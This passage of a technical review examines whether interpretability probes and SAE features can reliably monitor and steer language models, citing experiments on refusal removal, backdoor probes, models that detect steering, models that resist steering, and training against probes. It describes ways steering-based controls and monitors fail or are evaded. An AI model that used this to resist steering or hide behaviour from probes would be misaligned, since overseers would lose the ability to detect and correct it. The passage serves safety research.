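The audits also use a fixed list of responses, and adding another could help even if the reading stayed the same. Suppose the controller for the two accommodation requests could send a case to a reviewer, with a loss of 0.15 either way for the delay and cost. It would send both requests to the reviewer, and the gap would fall from 0.2625 to 0.10. The probe in the Gemini cascade similarly passes uncertain cases to a language model.

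### Information from outside the model

A reviewer who reads only the text cannot tell the two identical chemistry questions apart. The operator has to obtain the officer's authorisation from another source, such as a verified account, and give it to the controller alongside the reading. The feature then only has to identify the subject of the request, which is much easier than inferring who sent it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes a similar approach to security work, combining stronger baseline safeguards for all users with a pilot of trusted access for defenders.

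Verifying someone's status still does not establish what they intend to do. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) argues that a system can check afterwards whether an action stayed within a budget, but can never confirm that it matched the user's intent, because nobody can observe the user's mind. Li and Shen could give an exact definition of full information because they wrote the situations themselves. An operator has to define it as the best evidence available, and a controller that uses all of it will sometimes help an authorised person who means harm.

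## Whether a feature that predicts a behaviour also controls it

When a controller chooses to steer a model, it relies on the control premise, which is that editing activations along a feature changes the behaviour in question and little else. This premise can be false even for a feature that predicts the behaviour perfectly.

### Two numbers that always move together

Suppose an activation has two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which are equal in every text a developer has collected. The harmfulness of the model's answer is $y = 3x_2$. The developer trains a probe that uses only the first number and returns $3x_1$. The probe is correct on every collected text. For example, on the activation (2, 2), the probe returns 6 and the harmfulness is 6. A controller then steers the model by setting $x_1$ to 0. The probe now returns 0, but the harmfulness is still 6 because it depends only on $x_2$.

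More texts of the same kind would not reveal the mistake. Consider all models with

$$y = 3x_2 + c\,(x_1 - x_2)$$

for some constant $c$. They behave identically on the collected texts, because $x_1 - x_2$ is always zero there. But changing $x_1$ from 2 to 0 changes the harmfulness by $-2c$. That is a fall of 6 if $c$ is 3, no change if $c$ is 0, and a rise of 6 if $c$ is −3. The data fit all three models equally well.

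*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves a general version of this for a broad class of models. If an edit moves activations in a direction in which they did not vary in the data, no score computed from activations and outputs can determine the size of the edit's effect, or even its sign. This applies to the usual ways of finding a feature, which are correlations, differences between group averages and probe weights. In the paper's experiments, nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside the directions in which the prompts' activations varied. Each comparison used a group of at most eleven prompts, whose activations can vary in at most ten directions, so larger groups would cover more of the edit.

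A developer who has the model's weights can get the missing information from the gradient $\nabla F(h)$, which gives the change in an output $F$ per small change in each number of the activation. Guo and colleagues define the attribution of an edit $\Delta(h)$ as its predicted effect, averaged over prompts:

$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(h)\cdot\nabla F(h)\big]$$

In the toy model, the gradient is (0, 3) and the edit is (−2, 0), so the attribution is 0, but the probe predicts a change of −6. This is an omitted-variable error, since the probe assigns $x_2$'s effect to $x_1$. A probe can also be wrong if the output depends nonlinearly on the activation, or if the edit is largest on the prompts where the model is most sensitive to it. Guo and colleagues show that these three terms account exactly for the gap between a linear probe's prediction and the attribution.

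The gap is large in real models. The researchers tested four pairs of models and SAEs on eleven tasks, and the change that a probe implied was typically tens to hundreds of times larger than the attribution. They also removed single features. When a removal changed the output, the gradient correctly predicted whether the output rose or fell in 91% to 97% of cases, and the probe did so in 17% to 35%. The probe did worse than a coin toss, presumably in part because it read only the last token. If a feature is active only on earlier tokens, the probe predicts no change, which counts as wrong.

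In one example, Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A standard discovery method ranked one feature first for this task, but removing it barely changed the probability. Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised the probability to 0.403, although that edit was only a quarter as large. The researchers chose this example after seeing the results, so it shows that a lower-ranked feature can have a larger effect, but not how often this happens.

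### Accurate probes that change nothing

The toy developer was unlucky to get a probe that read the wrong number. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show that a common way of fitting probes makes this kind of failure likely. They studied regression probes, which predict a quantity instead of a yes-or-no label. For each independent direction in which activations vary, the fitted weight is

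$$w = \frac{\mathrm{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n}$$

Here cov is the covariance between the activation's position along that direction and the target, $\sigma^2$ is the variance along the direction, $n$ is the number of examples, and $\lambda$ is a penalty on large weights. With no penalty, the probe divides by the variance alone, so a tiny chance covariance can produce a huge weight on a direction along which activations hardly vary.

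Suppose the model uses a direction with a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1 with the target. Another direction is unrelated to the target and has a variance of 0.0001. With 8,000 examples and a target with a standard deviation of 1, chance would typically give this second direction a covariance of about 0.0001 with the target. Without a penalty, the useful direction gets a weight of 0.25 and the useless one a weight of about 1. With $\lambda/n$ set to 1, the weights become 0.2 and about 0.0001.

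Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B with 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19", where the model's next digit gives the decade. To test a direction, they replaced the component of one person's activation along that direction with the component from another person's. If the model uses the direction to represent birth year, its answer should move to the second person's decade. With no edit, the mean squared error was 13.7, or typically about 3.7 decades.

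The probe fitted without a penalty was the most accurate on the data used to fit it, but editing along its direction left the error at 13.7. The best penalised probe fitted the data less well, but editing along its direction cut the error to 7.1. Distributed alignment search, which learns a direction by trying interventions and improving on the results, reached 6.4. The penalised probe's direction was 26° from the one learned by distributed alignment search, while the unpenalised probe's was 85° away, nearly perpendicular.

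Testing the probes on new people would have exposed the problem here. In a separate split of the data, the unpenalised probe's prediction error rose from 0.05 to 0.38, while the penalised probe's hardly changed. But the same check did not expose the problem in a small transformer the researchers also studied. The unpenalised probe was about eleven times more accurate than the penalised one on new data, yet edits along the unpenalised probe's direction had almost no effect.

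A penalty is therefore worth using, but a developer can't choose its size by the probe's accuracy. As Emneby and colleagues raised the penalty, the probe fitted its data steadily worse, while its edits became more effective and then less so. They found the best penalty by testing interventions. Even with that penalty, the error of 7.1 corresponds to missing by more than two and a half decades, so the direction gives only partial control. The theory also covers only regression probes, while most safety probes are classifiers.

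Steering with classifier directions has failed too. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, tested whether a signal that predicts factual errors could also correct them. They gave 500 trivia questions to seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters and trained probes to tell right answers from wrong ones. They then added the difference between the average activations for the two groups to each model's activation just before it answered. They tried six strengths, three in each direction. None of the 42 combinations of model and strength corrected any wrong answers.

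The probes were mediocre detectors, with AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.73. In all five models with at least 410 million parameters, the probability the model assigned to its own answer predicted errors better than the probes did. The probes are still useful for flagging because they can give a warning before the model writes anything.

The experiment was a hard test for steering because Roy and colleagues added the same vector for every question at a given strength, although each question has a different answer. A general push towards accuracy can't make a model produce a fact it never learned. It might still have made the model admit that it didn't know, but the test counted only correct answers. A score of exactly zero is surprising, since each model had roughly 180 to 450 wrong answers, and an edit that changed many of them would probably have made a few right by luck. The researchers edited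 only one layer and one position, and they acknowledge that they can't distinguish a direction with no causal role from a badly set up edit.

A test on backdoors gave a similar result. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a particular trigger in the prompt switches on. Anthropic had reported that simple probes could detect models with such behaviour. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues built a probe direction from the six questions in Anthropic's work and steered 16 backdoored models along it. This worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but somebody who downloads a backdoored model doesn't know the trigger.

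### Features that are easy to understand

One might expect SAE features to control models better than probes do, because the SAE's decoder builds activations from them. Many people also assume that more interpretable features steer better. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this second assumption by training 90 SAEs on three models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity.

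They scored interpretability by having a language model describe a feature from examples and then predict which new texts would activate it. For steering, they used a score from Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, a benchmark in which even simple baselines outperformed SAEs at steering. A judge rates each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contains the intended concept ($C$), follows the user's instruction ($I$) and reads fluently ($F$). The score is the harmonic mean:

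$$\frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

An answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. If any rating is 0, the score is 0, so an answer that repeats the word "cake" a hundred times gets no credit for containing the concept.

The rankings of SAEs by interpretability and by steering agreed weakly, with a Kendall's tau of 0.298 on a scale from −1 to 1. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE was also better at steering in about 65% of pairs. The link was strongest among SAEs with about 50 active features (0.54) and absent or slightly negative among those with 500 or more.

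Wang and colleagues then selected features by amplifying each one and measuring how much this changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. Steering with the features that caused the largest changes raised the score by an average of 52.5% over the best earlier selection method, though some of the gain may come from trying several groups of features and keeping the best for each SAE. Among features selected this way, interpretability no longer predicted how well steering worked. These correlations compare whole SAEs, so they don't show which of two features in the same SAE will steer better.

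Arad and colleagues developed the earlier selection method in 2025. It distinguishes features by their effect on the output instead of by the inputs that activate them, which are what feature names mostly describe. According to Wang and colleagues' description of that work, many SAE features hardly steer the model, but steering works well with features chosen for their effect on the output.

Even a description of a feature's outputs may not be enough to tell whether it will steer the model. Researchers on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread collected ten groups of three to five features whose standard descriptions looked alike, but only one in each group steered the model on a given prompt. For the question "What is the color of a sapphire?", three features seemed to be about blue, judging by the output tokens they directly made more likely. But one of them was not specific to blue, either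 in the texts that activated it most or in its effects on later features. An operator choosing a feature by label could easily have picked that one.

Some units are better for steering than for detection. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used a language model's existing neurons, so they needed neither an SAE nor labeled examples. An active neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, in proportion to its activity. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons based on both what activates them and what they contribute to the output. The neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples, but worked about as well as trained methods when used as steering vectors. A developer who ranked candidates by detection alone would have rejected these neurons.

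*Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) also found an advantage for methods tied to the output. It compared several interpretability methods on four models, using 210 open-ended prompts, such as the start of a haiku, that a model could plausibly answer on almost any topic. The logit lens, which translates an activation directly into scores for the model's output tokens, was generally best at inserting simple topics. SAEs and probes did worse, which the researchers attribute to wrong SAE labels and to accidental correlations that probes pick up. Even on these easy cases, which the researchers meant as an upper limit, all the methods were inconsistent across features and models, and asking for the topic in the prompt worked better.

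### Weak edits and broken text

Steering tests can make a feature seem to control a behaviour better than it does. An edit that hardly affects the model will preserve its abilities, and a developer may take this as a sign of precision. Another edit may damage the model so badly that it writes nonsense, which an automatic judge may mistake for the intended behaviour.

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, designed an evaluation to catch both errors. They tried to remove a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. They first computed an ordinary steering vector by taking the average activation for prompts the model had refused and subtracting the average for harmful prompts it had answered. They then found the SAE features whose directions were most similar to that vector and removed between 50 and 3,200 of them. They counted an answer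 as a success only if a safety judge classified it as unsafe and it passed automatic coherence checks.

On Gemma 2 9B, the SAE method's apparent advantage in precision mostly disappeared when the two methods were compared at equal success rates. In the first comparison, the model's score on a knowledge test went from 68% to 69% when 800 features were removed, and to 63% with the ordinary vector. But the vector produced harmful answers to 31% of the requests, and the SAE method to only 15%. When the researchers weakened the vector so that both methods succeeded equally often, the difference in test scores shrank to 0.6 percentage points. At a higher matched success rate, the SAE method lowered the score slightly more than the vector did.

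They next compared edits of the same size, measured relative to the length of the activation. The SAE method now produced harmful answers 7 to 10 percentage points more often than the vector, which suggests that it was more effective for an edit of a given size. But the SAE method applied the whole edit at one layer, while the vector spread an edit of the same total size over every layer. The researchers repeated the test with the vector applied only at the SAE's layer, and again with the vector restricted to directions that the removed features could produce.

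| Edit size | SAE features removed | Harmful answers: SAE | Harmful answers: vector, same layer | Harmful answers: restricted vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 400 | 13.5% | 17.0% | 14.2% |
| 0.20 | 800 | 16.3% | 22.1% | 20.0% |
| 0.31 | 1,600 | 20.9% | 49.6% | 41.4% |

The SAE's advantage came from how the edits were spread across layers, and it reversed when the edits were made at the same layer. A second judge ranked the methods in the same order. Even the vector restricted to directions available to the SAE did better than the SAE.

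On two other models, the SAE method kept a large lead over the all-layer vector. On Gemma 2 27B, it produced coherent harmful answers to 75% of requests with an edit of 0.28, while the vector produced them for 43% with an edit more than twice as large. On Llama 3.1 8B, the SAE method led by 30 to 38 percentage points. Luo and colleagues did not repeat the same-layer test on either model, and these leads may also shrink or reverse in that test.

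In one of the strongest edits, the researchers removed 3,200 features from Gemma 2 9B, and only 31% of the outputs were coherent. A person read 30 of the incoherent outputs that the safety judge had labelled unsafe, and all 30 were degenerate text that gave the user no meaningful help. Without the coherence check, the researchers would have counted such outputs as successes.

The coherence check alone was not enough on a smaller model, Gemma 2 2B. Removing 1,600 features seemed to produce coherent harmful answers to 47.7% of requests, but the figure was 0.8% under a second judge, which checks whether the answer does what was requested. The two judges were much closer on the ordinary vector, at 42.3% and 36.3%. They also agreed within about two percentage points on the SAE results for Llama, where the prompts came from the same source, so the second judge wasn't simply unsuited to the requests.

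### Side effects

An edit that changes the intended behaviour may also change others. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) gave an early and clear example in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*. They looked for features that were active while Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refused to write a manual for making a Molotov cocktail. They clamped candidates to a high value, measured how often the model refused other requests, and kept the feature with the strongest and most consistent effect.

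| Intervention | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Knowledge score | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| Safety instruction in the prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Feature clamped at 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Feature clamped at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

The feature clearly affects refusal, and the researchers had chosen it by intervention. However, with the stronger clamp, the model refused two thirds of harmless requests and lost more than half of its mathematical ability. It didn't refuse any of the knowledge or mathematics questions, so the lower scores reflect worse answers. The safety instruction had a smaller effect on single requests, but it barely lowered the knowledge and mathematics scores, and it cut the success rate of attacks spread over several messages from 55.9% to 29.4%,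 slightly better than the stronger clamp's 32.6%.

The clamp acted on every prompt, so a gate could have prevented the damage on the mathematics problems, but not on prompts that triggered the gate. If a false alarm or a borderline request triggers an edit like this one, the user gets an answer from a much less capable model.

A developer can also miss side effects by running the wrong tests. As a control, Luo and colleagues removed 1,600 randomly chosen features from Gemma 2 9B. The model's knowledge score fell only from 69% to 68%, and it still refused nearly all harmful requests, but its score on mathematics problems that require written working fell from 70% to 38%. Harabor and colleagues likewise warn that multiple-choice tests can miss damage to a model's written answers. A multiple-choice answer depends on a single token, whereas a small error at any step of a worked solution can spoil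 the rest.

With 600 mathematics problems, Luo and colleagues could estimate the difference between two methods only to within about three percentage points. "No significant loss" on a test of that size could still mean a loss of two points, which an operator might not accept for a product that answers millions of questions.

Side effects also depend on steering strength, and they need not change gradually as it increases. DSAS and activation capping vary the strength of steering along a fixed direction, so they assume that stronger steering produces more of the same effect. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) describes a single steering vector that performs four different tasks at four different strengths, including making answers negative in tone. Hewitt also made two vectors that each steer for one task but, when added together, steer for an unrelated third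 task. A system that applied two such corrections at once could produce a behaviour that neither produces alone.

Hewitt trained these vectors to behave this way, so they don't show that ordinary features often do. Hewitt argues, however, that they are no more artificial than average differences or SAE directions. The possibility of such behaviour is enough reason to test a controller across the whole range of strengths and combinations it can apply, because safe behaviour at strengths 1 and 3 doesn't guarantee safe behaviour at 2.

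Average results also hide differences between cases. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) describes steering vectors as effective on average, though the size of the effect varies. Suppose steering lowers a harmfulness score by 4 on half of a system's prompts and raises it by 2 on the other half. The average effect is a fall of 1, but an open-loop system would make half of its answers worse. Developers therefore need to compare steered and unsteered answers to the same prompts and look at the distribution of changes, particularly on prompts that would trigger the controller.

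### Choosing features by intervention

Supporters of feature steering can reply that most of these failures came from choosing features by the wrong standard, and that developers should choose them by their effect on the model's behaviour. Several of the same studies show that this helps. Emneby and colleagues found a useful penalised probe by testing interventions, and Wang and colleagues improved steering by selecting features that changed the model's predictions. In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, sets of features selected by attribution had larger average effects on new prompts than sets selected by correlation or probe weights. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers applied attribution to a safety problem.

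Attribution is practical for narrowing down a large dictionary because it takes one backward pass per prompt instead of a separate experiment for every feature. However, it predicts the effect of a small edit, and a large edit can move the activation to a region where the gradient is different. It also needs a single number to represent the behaviour, such as the probability of the word "Turkish". Such a number is hard to calculate for whether a coding agent will deceive its user over the next thousand tokens. A developer still has to apply the selected edit at full strength and examine what the model writes.

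A set of features can give fairly clean control even if its members do little individually. In Gemma 2 9B, removing the most refusal-related feature alone raised the rate of harmful answers to at most 4%. Removing 800 features raised it to about 16%, while knowledge, mathematics and the refusal of harmless requests all stayed close to normal. An operator can't understand such an edit from the name of any one feature, but can measure its effects. However, this result concerns removing refusals, and a safety system would usually need to add them. When Luo and colleagues tested adding refusals, the ordinary steering vector preserved the model's abilities better than SAE features did.

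It is therefore reasonable to assume that a particular edit to a feature will control a behaviour if a developer has tested that edit on prompts like those the system will receive, at the layers, tokens and strengths the controller will use. The tests have to include harmless requests and long written tasks, and they should compare the edit with a prompt instruction and with an ordinary vector at the same layer. The developer also has to consider side effects when selecting the feature, because the one with the strongest effect on the target behaviour can cause unacceptable damage elsewhere, as the refusal experiment on Phi-3 Mini showed.

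Developers can use one feature to detect a behaviour and another to change it. With separate vectors, as in CAST, a developer can choose the detection vector based on its error rates and the steering vector based on its measured effects, and can replace either while keeping the other. An accurate probe is then still useful for detection even if editing it has no effect.

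## How an intervention changes what is read afterwards

A controller that steers a model decides at each token whether to keep intervening, based on activations it has already altered. The persistence premise is that the reading stays valid while this happens. The main threat to this premise is intervention-induced shift, a change in the distribution of activations that the intervention itself causes. New inputs and model updates also shift readings, but an operator can measure their effects with the controller switched off. Intervention-induced shift appears only while the controller is running, and its size depends on the strength of the intervention.

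The shift can appear immediately in the layer the system edits, or only after the next round of training. A reading can remain reliable over one of these time scales but not the other.

### At the edited layer

If an operator clamps a "deception" feature at 0 and then reads it at the same layer, the reading is 0 at every token, whatever the model writes. The reading is correct, but only because the clamp sets it, so it no longer carries any information about the model.

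An edit can also change the reading much more than it changes the model. Suppose a model represents some state $s$ with two numbers, which are equal in all ordinary text:

$$s = 0.3\,x_1 + 0.7\,x_2$$

A feature reads only $x_1$. Since the two numbers are normally equal, the reading normally equals the state, and the feature passes every accuracy test. On one text, both numbers are 2, so the reading and the state are too. The controller then sets $x_1$ to 0. The reading drops to 0, but the state drops only to 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 2 = 1.4. A controller that stops intervening once the reading is below 0.5 would stop here, with 70% of the state still in place.

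The edit does give some control over the state, and setting $x_1$ to −4.67 would bring the state to 0. But the edit also changes what the reading means. On ordinary text, a reading of 0 corresponded to a state of 0, but after the edit it corresponds to a state of 1.4. This can happen with real features too. In June 2026, researchers reported that they had restored a suppressed behaviour while its feature was still clamped.

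The toy reading goes wrong because the edit creates a combination, (0, 2), that never occurs in ordinary text. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, give a formula for how easily an ideal detector could notice that somebody has added a vector $v$ at strength $\alpha$:

$$\alpha\sqrt{v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number in the activation varies and which numbers vary together. For a single number, the formula gives the size of the edit divided by the standard deviation. It assumes that activations follow a normal distribution with the same covariance for every prompt.

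The direction of an edit can matter more than its length. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.99. Lowering only $x_1$ by 2 gives a distance of 14.2 standard deviations. Lowering both by 2 is a longer edit, but its distance is only 2.0 because the two often fall together. Lowering both also brings the reading and the state to 0.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa tested whether models can notice such edits by fine-tuning seven of them to report when a vector had been added. The best one detected 95.5% of vectors for concepts that were not in its training data, with no false alarms on unedited activations. In Gemma 2 9B, detection rose sharply from near zero at strengths below 1 to above 90% at a strength of 2, as the formula predicts. Without this training, the models rarely noticed edits. The training did not help them resist edits either, and when steered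 towards wrong answers, the trained models gave those answers more often than the originals did.

To check more simply how far an edit has moved an activation, many researchers compute the cosine similarity between the edited and unedited activations and the ratio of their lengths. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) did this in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, where they asked Gemma 3 27B to answer trivia questions and rate its confidence in each answer. They built a steering vector by subtracting the average activation on low-confidence trials from the average on high-confidence ones. They scaled it to 3% of the activation's length, then multiplied it by 2 or 5. The model stated higher confidence when they added the vector just after the answer, and lower confidence when they subtracted it.

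Askari, Teymourian and colleagues (2026) made much larger edits in *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers*. They took a small network that plans a route through a set of points and used probe directions to steer its choice of the next point.

| Activations compared | Cosine similarity | Ratio of lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, different unedited trials (5th to 95th percentile) | 0.997 to 1.000 | 0.90 to 1.11 |
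| Gemma, edit at strength 2 | 0.998 to 0.999 | 0.96 to 1.04 |
| Gemma, edit at strength 5 | 0.992 to 0.995 | 0.91 to 1.10 |
| Routing network, edit at strength 3 | 0.987 | 1.03 |
| Routing network, edit at strength 5 | 0.968 | 1.06 |
| Routing network, edit at strength 10 | 0.896 | 1.16 |

At strength 2, the edits to Gemma stayed within the range of ordinary variation. At strength 5, the cosine similarities fell below that range, although Kumaran and colleagues describe these edits as within it too. In the routing network, the strongest edit was about half as long as the activation, which is a large change, but ordinary activations there also vary widely. When Askari and colleagues compared unedited activations for randomly chosen unvisited points across different routing problems, the average cosine similarity was only about 0.37 in most of the later layers. A cosine similarity of 0.896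 therefore doesn't show that the edited activations were abnormal.

An edit can pass both of these checks and still be very unusual. Suppose activations typically lie 6 units from their average, and this variation is spread equally over 1,000 directions. The standard deviation along each direction is then about 0.19. An edit of 6 units along one of them moves the activation by an ordinary distance, but by the covariance formula that distance is 32 standard deviations. Activations probably vary more along steering directions than along most others, because researchers choose directions along which groups of texts differ. Even so, cosine and length alone can't confirm that an edit is ordinary.

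An ordinary activation can also be wrong for its context. In another test, Kumaran and colleagues replaced the activation after one answer with an unedited activation from a different trial. When it came from a high-confidence trial, the model reported more confidence in an answer it had originally given low confidence. A confidence probe on that activation would presumably have given a high reading, which would have been correct for the other question but not for this one.

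### In later layers

Later layers can compensate for a change to an earlier layer, because the activations of earlier tokens may still contain the original information. Researchers call this self-repair. Suppose a system lowers a feature from 2 to 0 at layer 9, and each of the next four layers adds back 0.5 by copying information from earlier tokens. The feature is back at 2 by layer 13, but a controller that reads only layer 9 records the intervention as successful.

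In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B rate how happy, sad or angry a short story was after each sentence, and trained probes to predict the ratings from the model's activations. When they steered along a probe's weights at a single layer, the ratings didn't change. Probes showed that the edit had an effect at that layer, but that the effect disappeared within a few layers. When they steered at every layer from 7 to 14, the effect lasted to the output.

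They attribute the fading to self-repair, but the model may instead hardly use the probe's direction, as with the birth-year probes that predicted well but had no effect when edited. Later layers would then have nothing to repair, and the later probes might not respond to the edit. Steering along the difference between two groups' average activations worked from a single layer, which fits this explanation. Under either explanation, a reading at the edited layer would have suggested that the edit had succeeded, even though the model's answers were unchanged.

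Other edits have effects that last through many layers. In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Morise (2026) fed the same Llama model a prepared text one token at a time and added a steering vector at layer 16 for one token only. The vector pushed the model towards asking a certain kind of question. Morise then used SAEs at layers 16, 20, 24, 28 and 31 to measure how close the model's active features were to those found in questions of that kind.

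The measure of closeness was the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If a feature is active in a share $p$ of the measured activations and a share $q$ of the target ones, it contributes

$$H\!\left(\tfrac{p+q}{2}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(p) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(q), \qquad H(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

The total is the sum over all features. A feature with equal shares contributes nothing, while one with shares of 10% and 50% contributes about 0.15 bits.

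At every layer, the divergence followed a smooth, roughly parabolic curve as Morise varied the strength of the pulse. It fell as the features approached the target pattern and rose again when the pulse was too strong. The best-matching strength was similar across layers. Later readings therefore responded to the pulse in an orderly way, which is encouraging for using them as feedback. However, the curves are averages over 200 texts with four pulse positions each, and a controller has to act on single readings, which could be much less regular.

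An edit can also change direction as it passes through the layers. Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained Gemma 2 9B to notice steering, then tracked the difference between edited and unedited activations from layer 28, where they added the vector, to the last layer. The difference started in a different direction for each concept but gradually turned towards a shared one, and its cosine similarity to that shared direction rose from about 0.2 to 0.75. A monitor that checks a later layer for the original steering direction could therefore miss an edit that is still affecting the model.

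This rotation was fairly predictable. A single linear map with an offset, fitted on 140 concepts, predicted the final difference for new concepts with a cosine similarity of 0.85, compared with 0.44 for rescaling the original vector. A similar map worked almost as well in the model before its special training. An operator could perhaps use such a map to work out how much of a later reading comes directly from the edit, although nobody in these studies tried it.

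A reading taken some layers after the last edit is therefore better evidence that the intervention worked than one taken at the edit. In the story experiment, it would have shown that the edit had faded. But it still needs testing on steered activations, because part of any change in it may just be the edit carried forward from earlier layers. The DSAS gates did well in such tests.

### Over later tokens

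The text a model writes under steering becomes part of the context for everything it writes next, so steering can affect probe readings even after it stops. Suppose steering makes a model begin its answer with a refusal. A harmfulness probe may then give low readings because the recent text is a refusal, and the controller may reduce the steering in response. If the model goes on to answer the harmful request anyway, those low readings were a poor predictor of what it would do without steering.

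Morise's pulse experiment suggests that one edit has little direct effect on the next token. The divergence at the next token did respond to the pulse, but the measurement covered the last four tokens, which still included the edited one. Letting the model choose the token at the pulse, instead of supplying the prepared one, made little difference at the next step. Morise concludes that a system has to repeat the edit to sustain its effect. But the test covered only one step, and a few changed words can matter much more over a whole answer.

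Over a whole answer, text altered by steering can lead a model to counteract it. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain everyday and technical subjects while steering every token towards an unrelated SAE feature. In one case, they asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate a probability while steering it towards a feature for body positions. The model first wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability. A judge model scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75, even though the steering was still active.

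The researchers call this endogenous steering resistance. They counted a case only if the model explicitly restarted and its last attempt scored higher than its first. Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers and improved in 3.8%. Four smaller models improved in less than 1%. None of the 7,892 answers without steering contained a restart.

A search for a cause inside the model found 26 features that differed between answers matched to their own question and answers matched to a different one. Holding all 26 at zero reduced the share of answers with repeated attempts from 7.4% to 5.5%, a cut of about 25%. Removing random features with similar activity did not reduce resistance. About half of the 26 features were more active on matched answers than on mismatched ones, so the result doesn't show that they form a detector for irrelevant text.

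These features are also an example of how steering can unintentionally change readings. In answers where the model corrected itself, they were 4.4 times as active during the irrelevant text as in answers without a correction, and still 2.1 times as active after the correction. If an operator had set a threshold on one of these features using unsteered answers, steering could trigger it by changing the text.

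The written text was enough to trigger a restart, so the model didn't need to detect the edit. Steering mainly made the correction harder. McKenzie and colleagues took the irrelevant openings that steering had produced and gave them to the same model without steering. It restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% in a matched test with steering. About 95% of its corrections succeeded, compared with about half under steering.

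It is harder to explain why the model stays on the subject after a restart. Using 447 answers with corrections, the researchers scored how well the steered model continued from different starting points. The average score was 8.7 with no earlier text, 30.4 after a relevant passage from an unsteered answer, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. The relevant passage therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest may be because the model's own wording was a better guide than the substitute passage, or because the correction activated other internal processes.

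A rate of 3.8% could still matter for a feedback controller, because it counts only explicit restarts and depends on the prompt. When the researchers added an instruction to stop and return to the subject after going off-topic, the rate rose to 14.8%. An operator who calibrated a controller with one system prompt could get different results with another. Increasing the steering strength is not a dependable remedy either, because resistance was most common at moderate strengths and stronger steering made the text repetitive.

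These experiments pushed the model away from a sensible answer, whereas a safety controller would be used to push it towards one. McKenzie and colleagues leave open whether models resist steering that concerns harm or honesty. If they do, a clamped feature could stay at its target while the answer returns to what the controller was meant to prevent.

### Over retraining

A controller can also affect the next version of the model it controls. Developers may leave out of the training data any answers that triggered an alarm, or train the model to avoid them. The next model's activations then differ partly because of the alarm.

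Perdomo and colleagues described the general problem in 2020 and called it performative prediction. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the data it was meant to predict. If $\theta$ stands for a predictor's settings and $D(\theta)$ for the data that result from using it, the predictor's actual error is

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on a single case $z$. Unlike in an ordinary prediction problem, $\theta$ appears twice, so changing the predictor changes both the loss on each case and which cases occur.

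Suppose an operator forecasts the number of harmful requests each week and sets stricter safeguards when the forecast is high, which discourages some users. If the forecast is $\theta$, the actual number is $20 - 0.5\theta$. A forecast of 20 is followed by 10 requests. The operator lowers the forecast to 10, and 15 requests arrive. The next two updates are followed by 12.5 and 13.75 requests, and the forecast eventually settles at about 13.3, where it equals the number of requests that follow. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles in this way if the loss function is well behaved and the data change little enough in response to the predictor.

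If users respond more strongly, so that the number of requests is $20 - 1.5\theta$, a forecast of 10 is followed by 5 requests, and retraining on each new result then leads to 12.5, 1.25 and 18.1. Each update fits the latest data perfectly, but the swings keep growing. Even when retraining settles, a different predictor might have a lower error on the data it would itself produce.

Training a model against a probe can make the probe less reliable. People often describe this problem with Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Training can lower a toxicity probe's score either by making the model less toxic or by moving toxic content into directions the probe doesn't measure.

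Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tested how well probes work after such training. They had Gemma 3 1B, a small model without safety training, reply to toxic comments from online discussions. A separate text classifier labeled each reply as toxic or non-toxic, and they trained the probes to predict these labels from the average activation over each reply.

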